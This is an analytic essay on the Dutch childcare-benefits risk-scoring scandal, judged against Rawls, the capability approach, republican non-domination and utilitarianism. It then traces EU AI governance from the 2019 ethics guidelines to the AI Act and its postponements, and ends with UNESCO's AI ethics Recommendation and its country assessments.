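*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model, which the benefits department had used since 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it compared new applications with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider. It gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. Employees then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score. Meanwhile the department could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents.

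One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, although the department's director said this alone could not produce a high score. The authority could document this use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the department said it had begun in 2013. Nationality is relevant to the allowance because foreign applicants must be lawful residents, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The authority concluded that using nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, as the Dutch tax publisher Nextens reported.

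The model therefore affected who came under suspicion, but people decided what an error would cost. The parents' losses depended on both. In 2004 the Council of State advised the government to include a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The government refused because it wanted the department to work like a machine, and parliament passed the law without the clause. Officials then chose to treat small errors as grounds for full repayment, and they asked the courts to confirm this so that they would have a precedent. The inquiry committee found that the courts had for years been harsher than the law required.

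The dates and numbers also suggest that the model played a limited part. Uijlenbroek placed many of the parents' troubles between 2010 and 2015, so some began before the model existed. One employee told the data protection authority that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications from each monthly run. At that rate, they would have received at most about 7,000 applications from the model between the start of 2013 and October 2018, far fewer than the 42,000 recognised parents. The true number of applications may be higher, because the department said that it checked, in principle, every application with a score above 0.8.

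The authority also found discrimination outside the model, in how employees looked for organised fraud. They searched the records for unusual numbers of applications from particular nationalities, and in two investigations they requested a list of all applicants of one nationality. Staff may also have influenced the model through its training. If they recorded minor mistakes as incorrect applications, the model would have learned to pick out parents who were likely to make them.

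A fair model would not have protected a parent who made a small mistake and was selected for a check from the penalty. Under a milder law, foreign parents would still have been wronged by the biased model, but mostly through delayed payments and having to send in documents. An adequate standard for judging the case has to cover both the selection and the penalty.

### Rawls and the least advantaged

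John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including political rights, freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities most benefit the least advantaged, a condition called the difference principle. Rawls ranked liberty above fair opportunity and fair opportunity above the difference principle, so a society may not take away basic liberties to make the poor richer.

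Rawls meant these principles for the basic structure of society, the main institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that this structure now includes AI, because courts, welfare offices and other institutions increasingly rely on it. AI systems in these institutions should therefore have a justification the public can accept, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

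Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody would know whether they would be a parent who misread a form. They would have little reason to agree to lose a year's allowance for that mistake when the state could instead reclaim only the part they were not entitled to. The forced sales and seizures also come close to the arbitrary seizure that Rawls's first principle forbids. If ministers had followed Gabriel's conditions in 2013, they would have had to publish the model's indicators with reasons for each, and to work out how full repayment would affect the poorest households before demanding it.

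The nationality indicator is harder to assess with Rawls's theory. He developed it for a closed society, whose members enter by birth and leave by death, and he wrote mainly about what citizens owe one another. The indicator counted against Dutch residents who were not citizens. A Rawlsian can extend the principles to everyone who lives under the same institutions, but must justify this with an argument that is not in the original theory.

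### Capabilities and the lives people lead

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. On this view, money matters because of what a person can do with it, which depends on her health, language, family duties and other circumstances. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others and control over one's environment, and holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. Sen declined to draw up a fixed list and left the choice of capabilities to public reasoning.

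In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen uses two Sanskrit words for justice, *niti* for correct rules and institutions and *nyaya* for the lives that people manage to lead under them. The Netherlands had much of what niti requires. Parents could file an objection, go to court or complain to an ombudsman. In late 2013 a committee of ministers under Rutte wrote to parliament that fraud and honest mistakes were different and that the authorities should act proportionately. But according to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee, the ministers' committee had virtually no influence on the tax authority's hard line, which was by then fully in force. Someone who looked only at the institutions could have called the country just while families were losing their homes.

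The capability approach also explains why identical demands harmed some families more than others. Faced with a debt of €12,000, one family may lose its savings and another its home, and a parent who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to get the paperwork wrong. But the approach explains less well why the treatment was wrong. A family that loses its home through illness may end up with the same capabilities as one that loses it through a false accusation, yet the state has done an injustice only to the second. Sen accepted that capabilities alone cannot account for the importance of fair procedures.

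In practice, officials also have to approve a system before they can see how people will live under it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed checking beforehand whether a person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. They applied this check to North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems and found that state agencies had a duty to notify people, but that nobody had a right to demand the notice.

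This is a useful check. The Dutch model would have done badly on notice, since even the employees did not know why it had picked a case. The system would have seemed adequate on challenge and correction, because parents had formal ways to contest a demand. In practice, the objection procedures were slow, and until October 2019 the courts generally sided with the department. To get closer to nyaya, the government would have had to track what happened to parents after a demand, including how many objections succeeded, how long they took and how many families fell behind on rent.

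### Living at someone else's discretion

Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of republican freedom, holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes a definition in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in certain of the other's choices "with impunity and at will". Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill. Conversely, interference need not reduce freedom if the people subject to it can control it.

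Pettit's standard implies that parents who never received a demand were wronged too. Any of the 583,000 households could have received a letter cancelling the year's allowance, and a parent who gave up the allowance for fear of such a letter would have lost something without anyone interfering with her. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, points out that a borrower whose bank uses an unaccountable algorithm is less dominated if she can go to another bank. Dutch parents depended on a single tax authority, which made their domination worse.

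Pettit argues that elections are not enough to prevent domination, because a majority can dominate a minority, and that people also need effective ways to contest decisions. This answers a possible defence of the department, that its officials were not acting at will because they were applying a law passed by an elected parliament. The answer is especially strong for foreign parents, who had no vote in national elections.

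Hamilton also reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that rule by algorithm could reduce domination under the right conditions, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less room for an official's moods and prejudices. The Dutch case partly supports this argument, since officials used their own judgement when they labelled parents grossly negligent. But the government had rejected the hardship clause to keep exceptions out, and parents suffered for it. A hardship clause alone would have left them at the mercy of the official who read their file. On Pettit's view, they needed an independent body that could overrule the official, preferably before their payments stopped.

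Non-domination gives less guidance on how severe the penalties should be. If parliament had kept full repayment after open debate, and an independent tribunal had heard every parent promptly and applied the rule correctly, the parents would have had a much weaker republican complaint but would still have lost their homes. Pettit can object if the rule ignores interests they share with other citizens, but that objection depends on what those interests are, which is the subject of the other theories.

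### Total benefit and three ways to recover money

For utilitarians, the right policy is the one with the greatest total benefit, counting everyone's welfare equally. The department's savings target looks like a crude utilitarian calculation that included only the money recovered. It left out nearly everything else a utilitarian would count, including poverty, broken relationships and the cost of putting things right. The €1.7 billion paid in compensation by the end of 2025 is 68 times the annual target of €25 million. A proper forecast in 2013 should have included the harm to wrongly accused parents, and would very probably have shown that the policy would do more harm than good.

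But the verdict would then depend on the size of the gains and losses. If full repayment had deterred enough fraud, the benefit to millions of taxpayers could have outweighed the ruin of a few thousand families. Rawls objected to utilitarianism mainly because it permits this kind of trade-off.

An invented example shows how far the standards diverge. A government must choose between three designs for a system that finds and recovers incorrect benefit payments.

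| Design | Money recovered per year | Average yearly income of the poorest families | Appeal before payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 million | €18,000 | Not guaranteed |
| B | €8 million | €19,000 | Not guaranteed |
| C | €7 million | €18,800 | Guaranteed |

A finance ministry that counts only the money recovered will choose A. A utilitarian would also count the effect on the families. Compared with A, design B costs the state €2 million and gives each of the poorest families €1,000 more, so B has the higher total if there are more than 2,000 such families. Design C has a higher total than A if there are more than 3,750. These thresholds are lower if an extra euro does more good for a poor family than for the average taxpayer, as most utilitarians believe.

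The difference principle taken alone favours B, which leaves the poorest with the highest income. Non-domination favours C, the only design under which officials cannot cut off a family's money before someone else has heard the family's side. Sen and Nussbaum would want to know what the families can do with their income, which the table does not show. They would probably lean towards C, however, because the €200 difference between B and C is less than €4 a week, while a payment that stops without warning can make a family lose its home.

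Rawls might agree with them, because his difference principle applies only after his other principles are satisfied. He counted fair hearings as part of the rule of law, which protects the basic liberties. If stopping a family's allowance without a hearing is a kind of arbitrary seizure, A and B fail to satisfy those prior principles, and the extra €200 in B cannot make up for that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) similarly recommends first excluding AI uses that violate minimum rights, then comparing those that remain.

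Rawls's first principle may not cover the appeal. His basic liberties protect personal property, but a benefit that the state has not yet paid out may not count as property. If it does not, the appeal is an ordinary matter of policy and B remains a possible choice. Even then, C could still be the better choice, because Rawls measured advantage by more than income and included the social conditions of self-respect, which a false accusation of fraud damages.

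The averages may also hide the worst-off families. Suppose that under B, 99 of every 100 poor families have €19,100 and one family, whose payments officials stopped by mistake, has €9,100. The average is still €19,000. If the appeal in C prevents such mistakes and every family has €18,800, the worst-off family has €9,700 more under C than under B. Rawls defined the least advantaged as a broad group, not the single unluckiest household, so this example does not refute B on his terms, but it does show that whoever defines the group can change the result.

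### Does AI ethics neglect power?

Maas argues that most work on responsible AI would have focused on the wrong problem in a case like this. She traces its guidelines to a liberal tradition, particularly John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. She reads the five principles that Jobin and colleagues found most often as all being ways to prevent or reduce harm. People who follow such guidelines may improve a system's behaviour without considering who had the authority to introduce it, or whether the people it affects could contest that decision.

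Other critics draw on the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, whose members sought to help free people by studying how societies keep them subordinate. In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff complains that researchers who measure bias often end up fixing industry's bugs for free, and that corporate guidelines contribute to ethics washing. He would rather they investigated who gains and who loses power through a technology, and whether the political community wants it at all.

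The history of the nationality indicator supports him. The department removed it in 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. An auditor concerned only with bias could have recorded an improvement, although parents still faced full repayment for another year. The five principles would have helped less with the repayment rule, which did not depend on AI, than with the model, where explicability counts against scores that staff cannot understand and justice counts against using nationality.

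Maas's charge is exaggerated as a description of the whole field, though. Floridi and colleagues had already argued for explicability partly because so few people design AI systems, which is an observation about power. Responsibility, one of the principles that Maas reads as harm prevention, also concerns who must answer to whom. Her remedies include external audits and giving affected people a say in how systems are designed, and many writers of guidelines would support both. Her complaint is more convincing as a criticism of priorities, because guidelines seldom specify who can force a powerful organisation to comply.

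Another, deeper reply is that showing that someone has power does not show that anything is wrong. The tax authority had power over parents, but the Council of State had power over the tax authority and used it in 2019 to end the all-or-nothing approach. The department also needed some power to stop the Bulgarian gang. A critic needs a standard such as rights, welfare or fair distribution to condemn one use of power and welcome another.

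Both critics largely accept this. Maas faults other writers on AI and power for giving no substantial account of why unequal power is wrong. She argues that domination prevents people from flourishing, which commits her to some view of what a flourishing life requires. Supporters of liberal neutrality, who do not want the state to justify its rules by ranking ways of life, would want that view to assume as little as possible about which lives are good. Mühlhoff describes a method that starts with a critique of power and then moves to moral judgement. This order is sensible because critics should find out whom a system serves before judging it. But moral judgement cannot wait entirely for the second step, because critics need it to decide whose power to investigate. In 2013, for example, Dutch politicians and journalists were investigating benefit fraudsters as the people who abused their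 position.

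## The European Union, from ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would treat a model like the Dutch one as high-risk, because public authorities would use it to help decide who may keep a benefit. Its developer would have to design it so that staff could understand its scores and overrule them. This duty goes back to voluntary guidelines from 2019. An expert group, legislators and two standards bodies have since worked on it, but as of December 2026 the duty is still not in force.

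### Fifty-two experts

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. In its call for applications, the Commission planned for up to 30 members and said that the group's results would not bind it. It then appointed 52 members from about 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions and had a seat in the group.

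Companies held more seats than any other kind of member. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from firms such as Google, Airbus and IBM, and only four experts in ethics. Including the industry's lobbying associations, industry had 26 members, half the group. Breton (2022), then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, gave similar figures for the final membership of 50: 23 from industry, 17 from universities, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. He explained that the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because it had to advise on investment as well as ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry dominated. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by the trade association DigitalEurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

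Industry may have had less power than its number of seats suggests. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) pointed out that the group worked by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, added that any member could have published a dissent and none did. But consensus also gives every bloc something close to a veto, which helps members who want a sentence removed more than those who want one added.

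The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December, with AI4People's five principles and ten requirements derived from them. More than 500 people and organisations commented over six weeks. For the final version of 8 April 2019, the group dropped the principle of beneficence, over which members had disagreed, and settled on seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
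- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group reduced the number of requirements mostly by merging them. For example, it combined the draft's separate requirements for human oversight and respect for human autonomy. It also added a new heading, societal and environmental well-being. The group called AI trustworthy if it was lawful, ethical and robust. It made "lawful" a separate item after the consultation because some commenters suspected that the draft offered ethics as a substitute for law.

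Nine months was a short time for 52 people to reach agreement, and members complained about the deadline. They had hoped to test the practical questions in the last chapter on a few real systems before publication, but ran out of time.

### Human oversight, from guideline to fine

The experts divided human agency and oversight into three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. Human agency meant that people who use a system or are affected by its decisions should be able to make informed choices. As the handbook chapter *Human Agency and Oversight* recounts, they should also have the protection against fully automated decisions that the GDPR already provided.

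The group described three models of human oversight. *Human oversight of AI systems*, written by lawyers for In Principle, explains them. A human in the loop takes an active part and can intervene in each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs. A human in command supervises the system's overall use and decides whether and when to use it. These models gave companies more definite guidance than the word "autonomy". But the Dutch employees who checked unexplained scores could still have counted as humans in the loop.

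After a pilot phase, the group published a revised set of questions in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The questions on human oversight cover which oversight model the developers use, whether the overseers have been trained and whether someone can safely stop the system. Under human agency, developers consider whether users might rely on the system too much. A project team can work through such questions in a meeting, though the Dutch department might have struggled to answer the one about reliance.

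However, ALTAI has no pass mark, and nobody outside the organisation has to see the answers. The OECD's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* notes that organisations can choose questions or add their own. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, criticises this approach for treating ethics as something to build in through checklists rather than a matter for continuing reflection and dispute. The expert group had itself warned in its draft that trustworthy AI was not about ticking boxes.

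Article 14 of the AI Act made human oversight a legal duty. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Dutch model would probably have failed to meet Article 14, because its bare scores gave employees little to interpret.

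The group addressed its guidelines to everyone who develops or uses AI, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. It also focuses on the overseer, while other parts of the Act address other people's agency by banning harmful manipulation, requiring that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, and giving them a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. Article 14 also provides no way to measure whether oversight is effective. Suppose an official reviews 80 flagged applications a day, the model is wrong about four of them, and she notices one. Three families a day then face an unjustified demand, even though a trained person with authority has looked at every file.

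A commentator in Harvard's JOLT Digest feared that the overseer, unable to catch every defect in the system, would become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for them. The Act partly guards against this by putting its duties on the provider and the deployer rather than the individual official. But a court hearing a negligence claim may still look first at the person who approved the decision.

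Technical standards are supposed to specify what effective oversight means. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the bodies are still working on the rest, including the one for human oversight. Once that standard exists, a system whose provider follows it will be presumed to comply with Article 14.

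Finally, a provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. ALTAI had no penalties. But the Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a tax authority that ignored its duties as a deployer might not be fined.

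### Who decides what counts as enough?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards organisations. Experts draft the standards, and national delegations vote on them. Many of the experts work for companies with an interest in the result. Groups that represent consumers and workers may take part and comment but cannot vote. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in these bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and whose standards the European Parliament cannot veto.

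In the case of the official with 80 files, someone has to decide whether catching one error in four is enough and how many minutes a reviewer needs for each file. The drafters could set these numbers or require each provider to choose and record its own. Either way, someone is deciding how many wrongly accused families are acceptable, and engineering expertise does not settle that.

One reply is that the Act itself contains the main political choices, such as which uses are high-risk. Another is that standards are voluntary, and the Commission can refuse to recognise a bad one or adopt its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A third is that officials who wrote all the technical detail would know less than engineers about how the systems work. These are good reasons to involve engineers, but the point about voluntariness is weak in practice. A provider that departs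 from the standard gives up the presumption of compliance and has to make its own case to the authorities, which few small companies will want to do.

It would be better if engineers worked out how to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the Commission or the legislators, who answer to voters at least indirectly, decided what share is high enough for a benefits system. The Act allows this but does not require it.

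The standards bodies have also influenced when the law takes effect. The European Parliament's research service reports that the missing standards were one of the reasons legislators gave in 2026 for postponing the high-risk rules.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 14 deals with a system and its overseers. Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess how their use of a system will affect people's fundamental rights. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do this before first using most kinds of high-risk system. So must banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health insurance.

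The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they face. It also explains who will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, using the AI Office's template.

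In the Dutch case, this might have been the most useful provision in the Act, because it covers the repayment rule as well as the model. An official required to write down what would happen to a foreign parent with a high score would have had to describe a stopped payment, a demand for documents the parent might not be able to read, and perhaps a large debt.

The official could then have gone ahead anyway. The authority receives the assessment but does not have to approve it, and an organisation that finds serious risks has no duty under Article 27 to give up its plan. It also does not have to consult the people affected, although the preamble to the Act encourages this. The Act's list of fines leaves out Article 27, so any penalty depends on national law. The experts had gone further in one respect in 2019. Smuha quotes their voluntary rule that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists,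 the use of a system "should not proceed in that form". Article 27 contains no equivalent.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), changed the AI Act's timetable. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*.

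| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most duties of transparency; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
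| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields such as benefits, hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers (originally 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, therefore, nobody yet has to comply with Article 14 or carry out an assessment under Article 27. The first high-risk duties will apply more than eight and a half years after the experts published their guidelines. The Omnibus also gives member states until August 2027 to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under official supervision. Other changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) include a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

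The delay can reasonably be defended, because without standards providers would have had to guess what effective oversight means, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies most. But postponement leaves the duties themselves largely unchanged, which disappoints those who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought that the EU had only gained time. People who want more protection object to the delay itself, because a parent whom a benefits model wrongly flags in the spring of 2027 can still rely on data protection law, but not on the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

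### A code for general-purpose models

The Act also covers general-purpose models, which companies adapt to many tasks. Their providers must document them and adopt a copyright policy. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The AI Office organised a second multi-stakeholder process to work out the details in a code of practice.

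Nearly 1,000 people took part when the drafting process opened in September 2024, including model developers, other companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The procedure differed from the expert group's. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the drafts, and everyone else commented. No participant had a veto, but access was unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society groups were mostly limited to crowded online meetings.

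The chairs published three drafts before the final code of 10 July 2025, which came more than two months late. Civil society groups objected most to a change in how the code treated large-scale discrimination. The first draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess it as a systemic risk, but in the third the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of these matter.

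One argument for the change is that discrimination usually happens when someone uses a model to sort job applicants or claimants, and the Act covers those uses in its high-risk rules. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because legislators have since postponed those rules from 2026 to December 2027. Another objection is that a developer can discover before release that its model rates applicants with foreign names lower, and is better placed to correct this than the thousands of firms that build on the model.

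By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Associations of authors and other rights holders thought the copyright chapter protected them too little. Both sides may be right about different chapters, so their opposing complaints do not show that the chairs found the right balance.

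Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission treats the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. However, as the European Parliament's research service points out, only an actual harmonised standard carries a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one on general-purpose models. For now, the code, written by 13 independent experts, supplies most of the detail that Parliament and the member states left open.

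### The red lines and the charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, called what he had seen there "ethics washing". He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list, but industry representatives then pushed successfully to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and named the head of DigitalEurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment.

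The draft of December 2018 supports this account, since it shows that the red lines had become concerns before the public consultation began. It puts several uses from Metzinger's list under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and notes that members had not agreed how far these uses raised concerns. For scoring citizens in a limited area of life, the group asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out.

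In the final guidelines, the group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against anything, so Metzinger went too far when he concluded that the guidelines contained no non-negotiable principles. But a company can agree that dignity is absolute and still deny that its own product violates it, and it has much less room to argue if the text names the practice.

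Industry was not behind every deletion. Metzinger also wanted to keep a section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control or becomes conscious. Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, the chair of AI4People, threatened to leave if these concerns stayed in, and the group cut them down to a footnote. Smuha also recalled that divisions on this question often cut across stakeholder groups. Six years later, the code of practice included loss of control as one of its four risks.

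Metzinger also accused companies of using the debate to delay legislation, and he had some evidence. In November 2018, the expert group suspended discussion of its second task, recommending policies, including laws, because the guidelines were behind schedule. But in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same group called on the EU to consider binding rules, such as mandatory audits, for AI that can significantly affect people's lives. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and several of Metzinger's red lines became law.

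| Metzinger's red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | None, because the Act exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | Banned since February 2025 |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person |
| AI that operates in disguise | No ban, but since August 2026 providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |

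This sequence shows that the guidelines did not prevent legislation. They may have delayed it, but only two years passed between the guidelines and the Commission's proposal. Most of the time until December 2027 went into negotiating the Act, waiting for standards and postponing the deadlines. A critic can reply that the law came because people like Metzinger complained. After the guidelines appeared, *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights group Access Now, also urged the Commission to lay down red lines. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two members of the expert group still protested in 2020 that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its White Paper, a step towards the Act. Both explanations can be true, since legislators drew their vocabulary from the guidelines and had reason to go further because of the critics.

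Metzinger's second objection was more philosophical. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that robust AI would help an untrustworthy government behave badly more effectively. The group had anticipated this objection and explained in the final text that it meant the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine. This answers the point about language, but it does less to address the problem of an untrustworthy government, which could complete all of ALTAI without becoming any better.

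In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that ethics washing by technology companies was on the rise, but warned against concluding that ethics is just public relations. She argued that critics who respond by dismissing ethics, which she called ethics bashing, mistake moral philosophy for nothing more than a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political action, or an academic pastime with no bearing on practical problems. She described it as a form of inquiry that people can use to question any practice or policy, including self-regulation.

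Metzinger's own case supports Bietti. His complaint about the red lines was an ethical argument, that some things are wrong whatever the benefit, and he used it to demand law. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he also called on universities to take the ethics debate out of industry's hands. Bietti's warning is a weaker defence of the expert group, because moral inquiry can be valuable even if a committee with four ethicists among 52 members and nine months to finish is a poor place to conduct it.

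Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, added that people who criticise AI can whitewash themselves, because the systems reflect what companies and their customers already wanted. The ninth ban, on apps that "undress" people in photographs, is an example. The apps had willing users, and no company needed an ethics guideline to know that this was wrong. EU legislators added the ban in the same regulation that postponed the rules on human oversight. They needed only a majority vote, whereas Metzinger's red lines had needed consensus.

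## UNESCO's Recommendation and its country assessments

On 23 November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022). It reaches far beyond Europe but, unlike the AI Act, is not backed by fines.

### What the member states agreed

The member states had asked for the standard in November 2019. In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed a group of experts, who worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that September. Government delegations then negotiated the wording, and on 25 June 2021 they approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

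The final text sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Its ten principles include most of what AI4People called for, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and add sustainability and public understanding of AI. It then lists steps for governments in eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender and culture.

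UNESCO's Recommendation has a partial rule for conflicts between principles, which AI4People lacked. Officials should weigh the principles in context, but they may limit a human right only if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. This rule would stop a benefits office from defending discrimination on the grounds that it saves money, though it would not help the hospital choose between its two cancer models. The member states also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that AI systems should not have legal personality.

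UNESCO's member states chose a recommendation rather than a treaty, so parliaments don't ratify it and each state applies it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's constitution does require members to submit recommendations to their national authorities and to report on what they have done, though they can meet the reporting requirement by stating that they have taken no action.

The Recommendation is not legally binding, which probably made its strong content easier for states to accept. Under it, public authorities should first assess whether AI is appropriate for a task, and states should prohibit uses that would violate human rights. Article 27 of the AI Act requires neither. China accepted the Recommendation's language against mass surveillance, although its police run one of the world's largest camera networks.

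### A questionnaire for countries and one for systems

The member states also asked UNESCO to develop two tools. The first, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire about a country. After some general questions, it covers five dimensions.

| Dimension | A typical question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Is there a data protection law, and has anyone assessed how well it works? | Links to laws and evaluations |
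| Social and cultural | Is there online content to train AI in the country's indigenous languages? | Policies, surveys of trust, figures on the gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics appear per head of population? | Research databases, course lists |
| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on jobs? | Policies, job advertisements, investment figures |
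| Technical and infrastructural | What share of the population has electricity? | International statistics |

An independent consultant or research organisation answers the questions with support from a national team, which ideally includes people from ministries, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO. UNESCO can fill in many of the figures from public databases, and the team may use local data where a database leaves the country out. The result is a country report with a plan for next steps.

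For almost every law and policy, the country assessments include a question about whether anyone has assessed its efficacy. This is useful for distinguishing laws that work from those that merely exist, but the question invites only a link to another document. The Dutch parents would have had no obvious way to get their experience into the legal section, and the model team has no seat for citizens as such.

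The questionnaire also measures a country's capacity to build AI more than its judgement about when to use it. It counts patents, contributions to AI software on GitHub and "Kaggle grandmasters", the top competitors on a data science website. The member states wanted to give societies a basis to "accept or reject" AI technologies. But no question covers whether a government has ever decided against a system, so a country that studied facial recognition and rejected it would get no credit for doing so.

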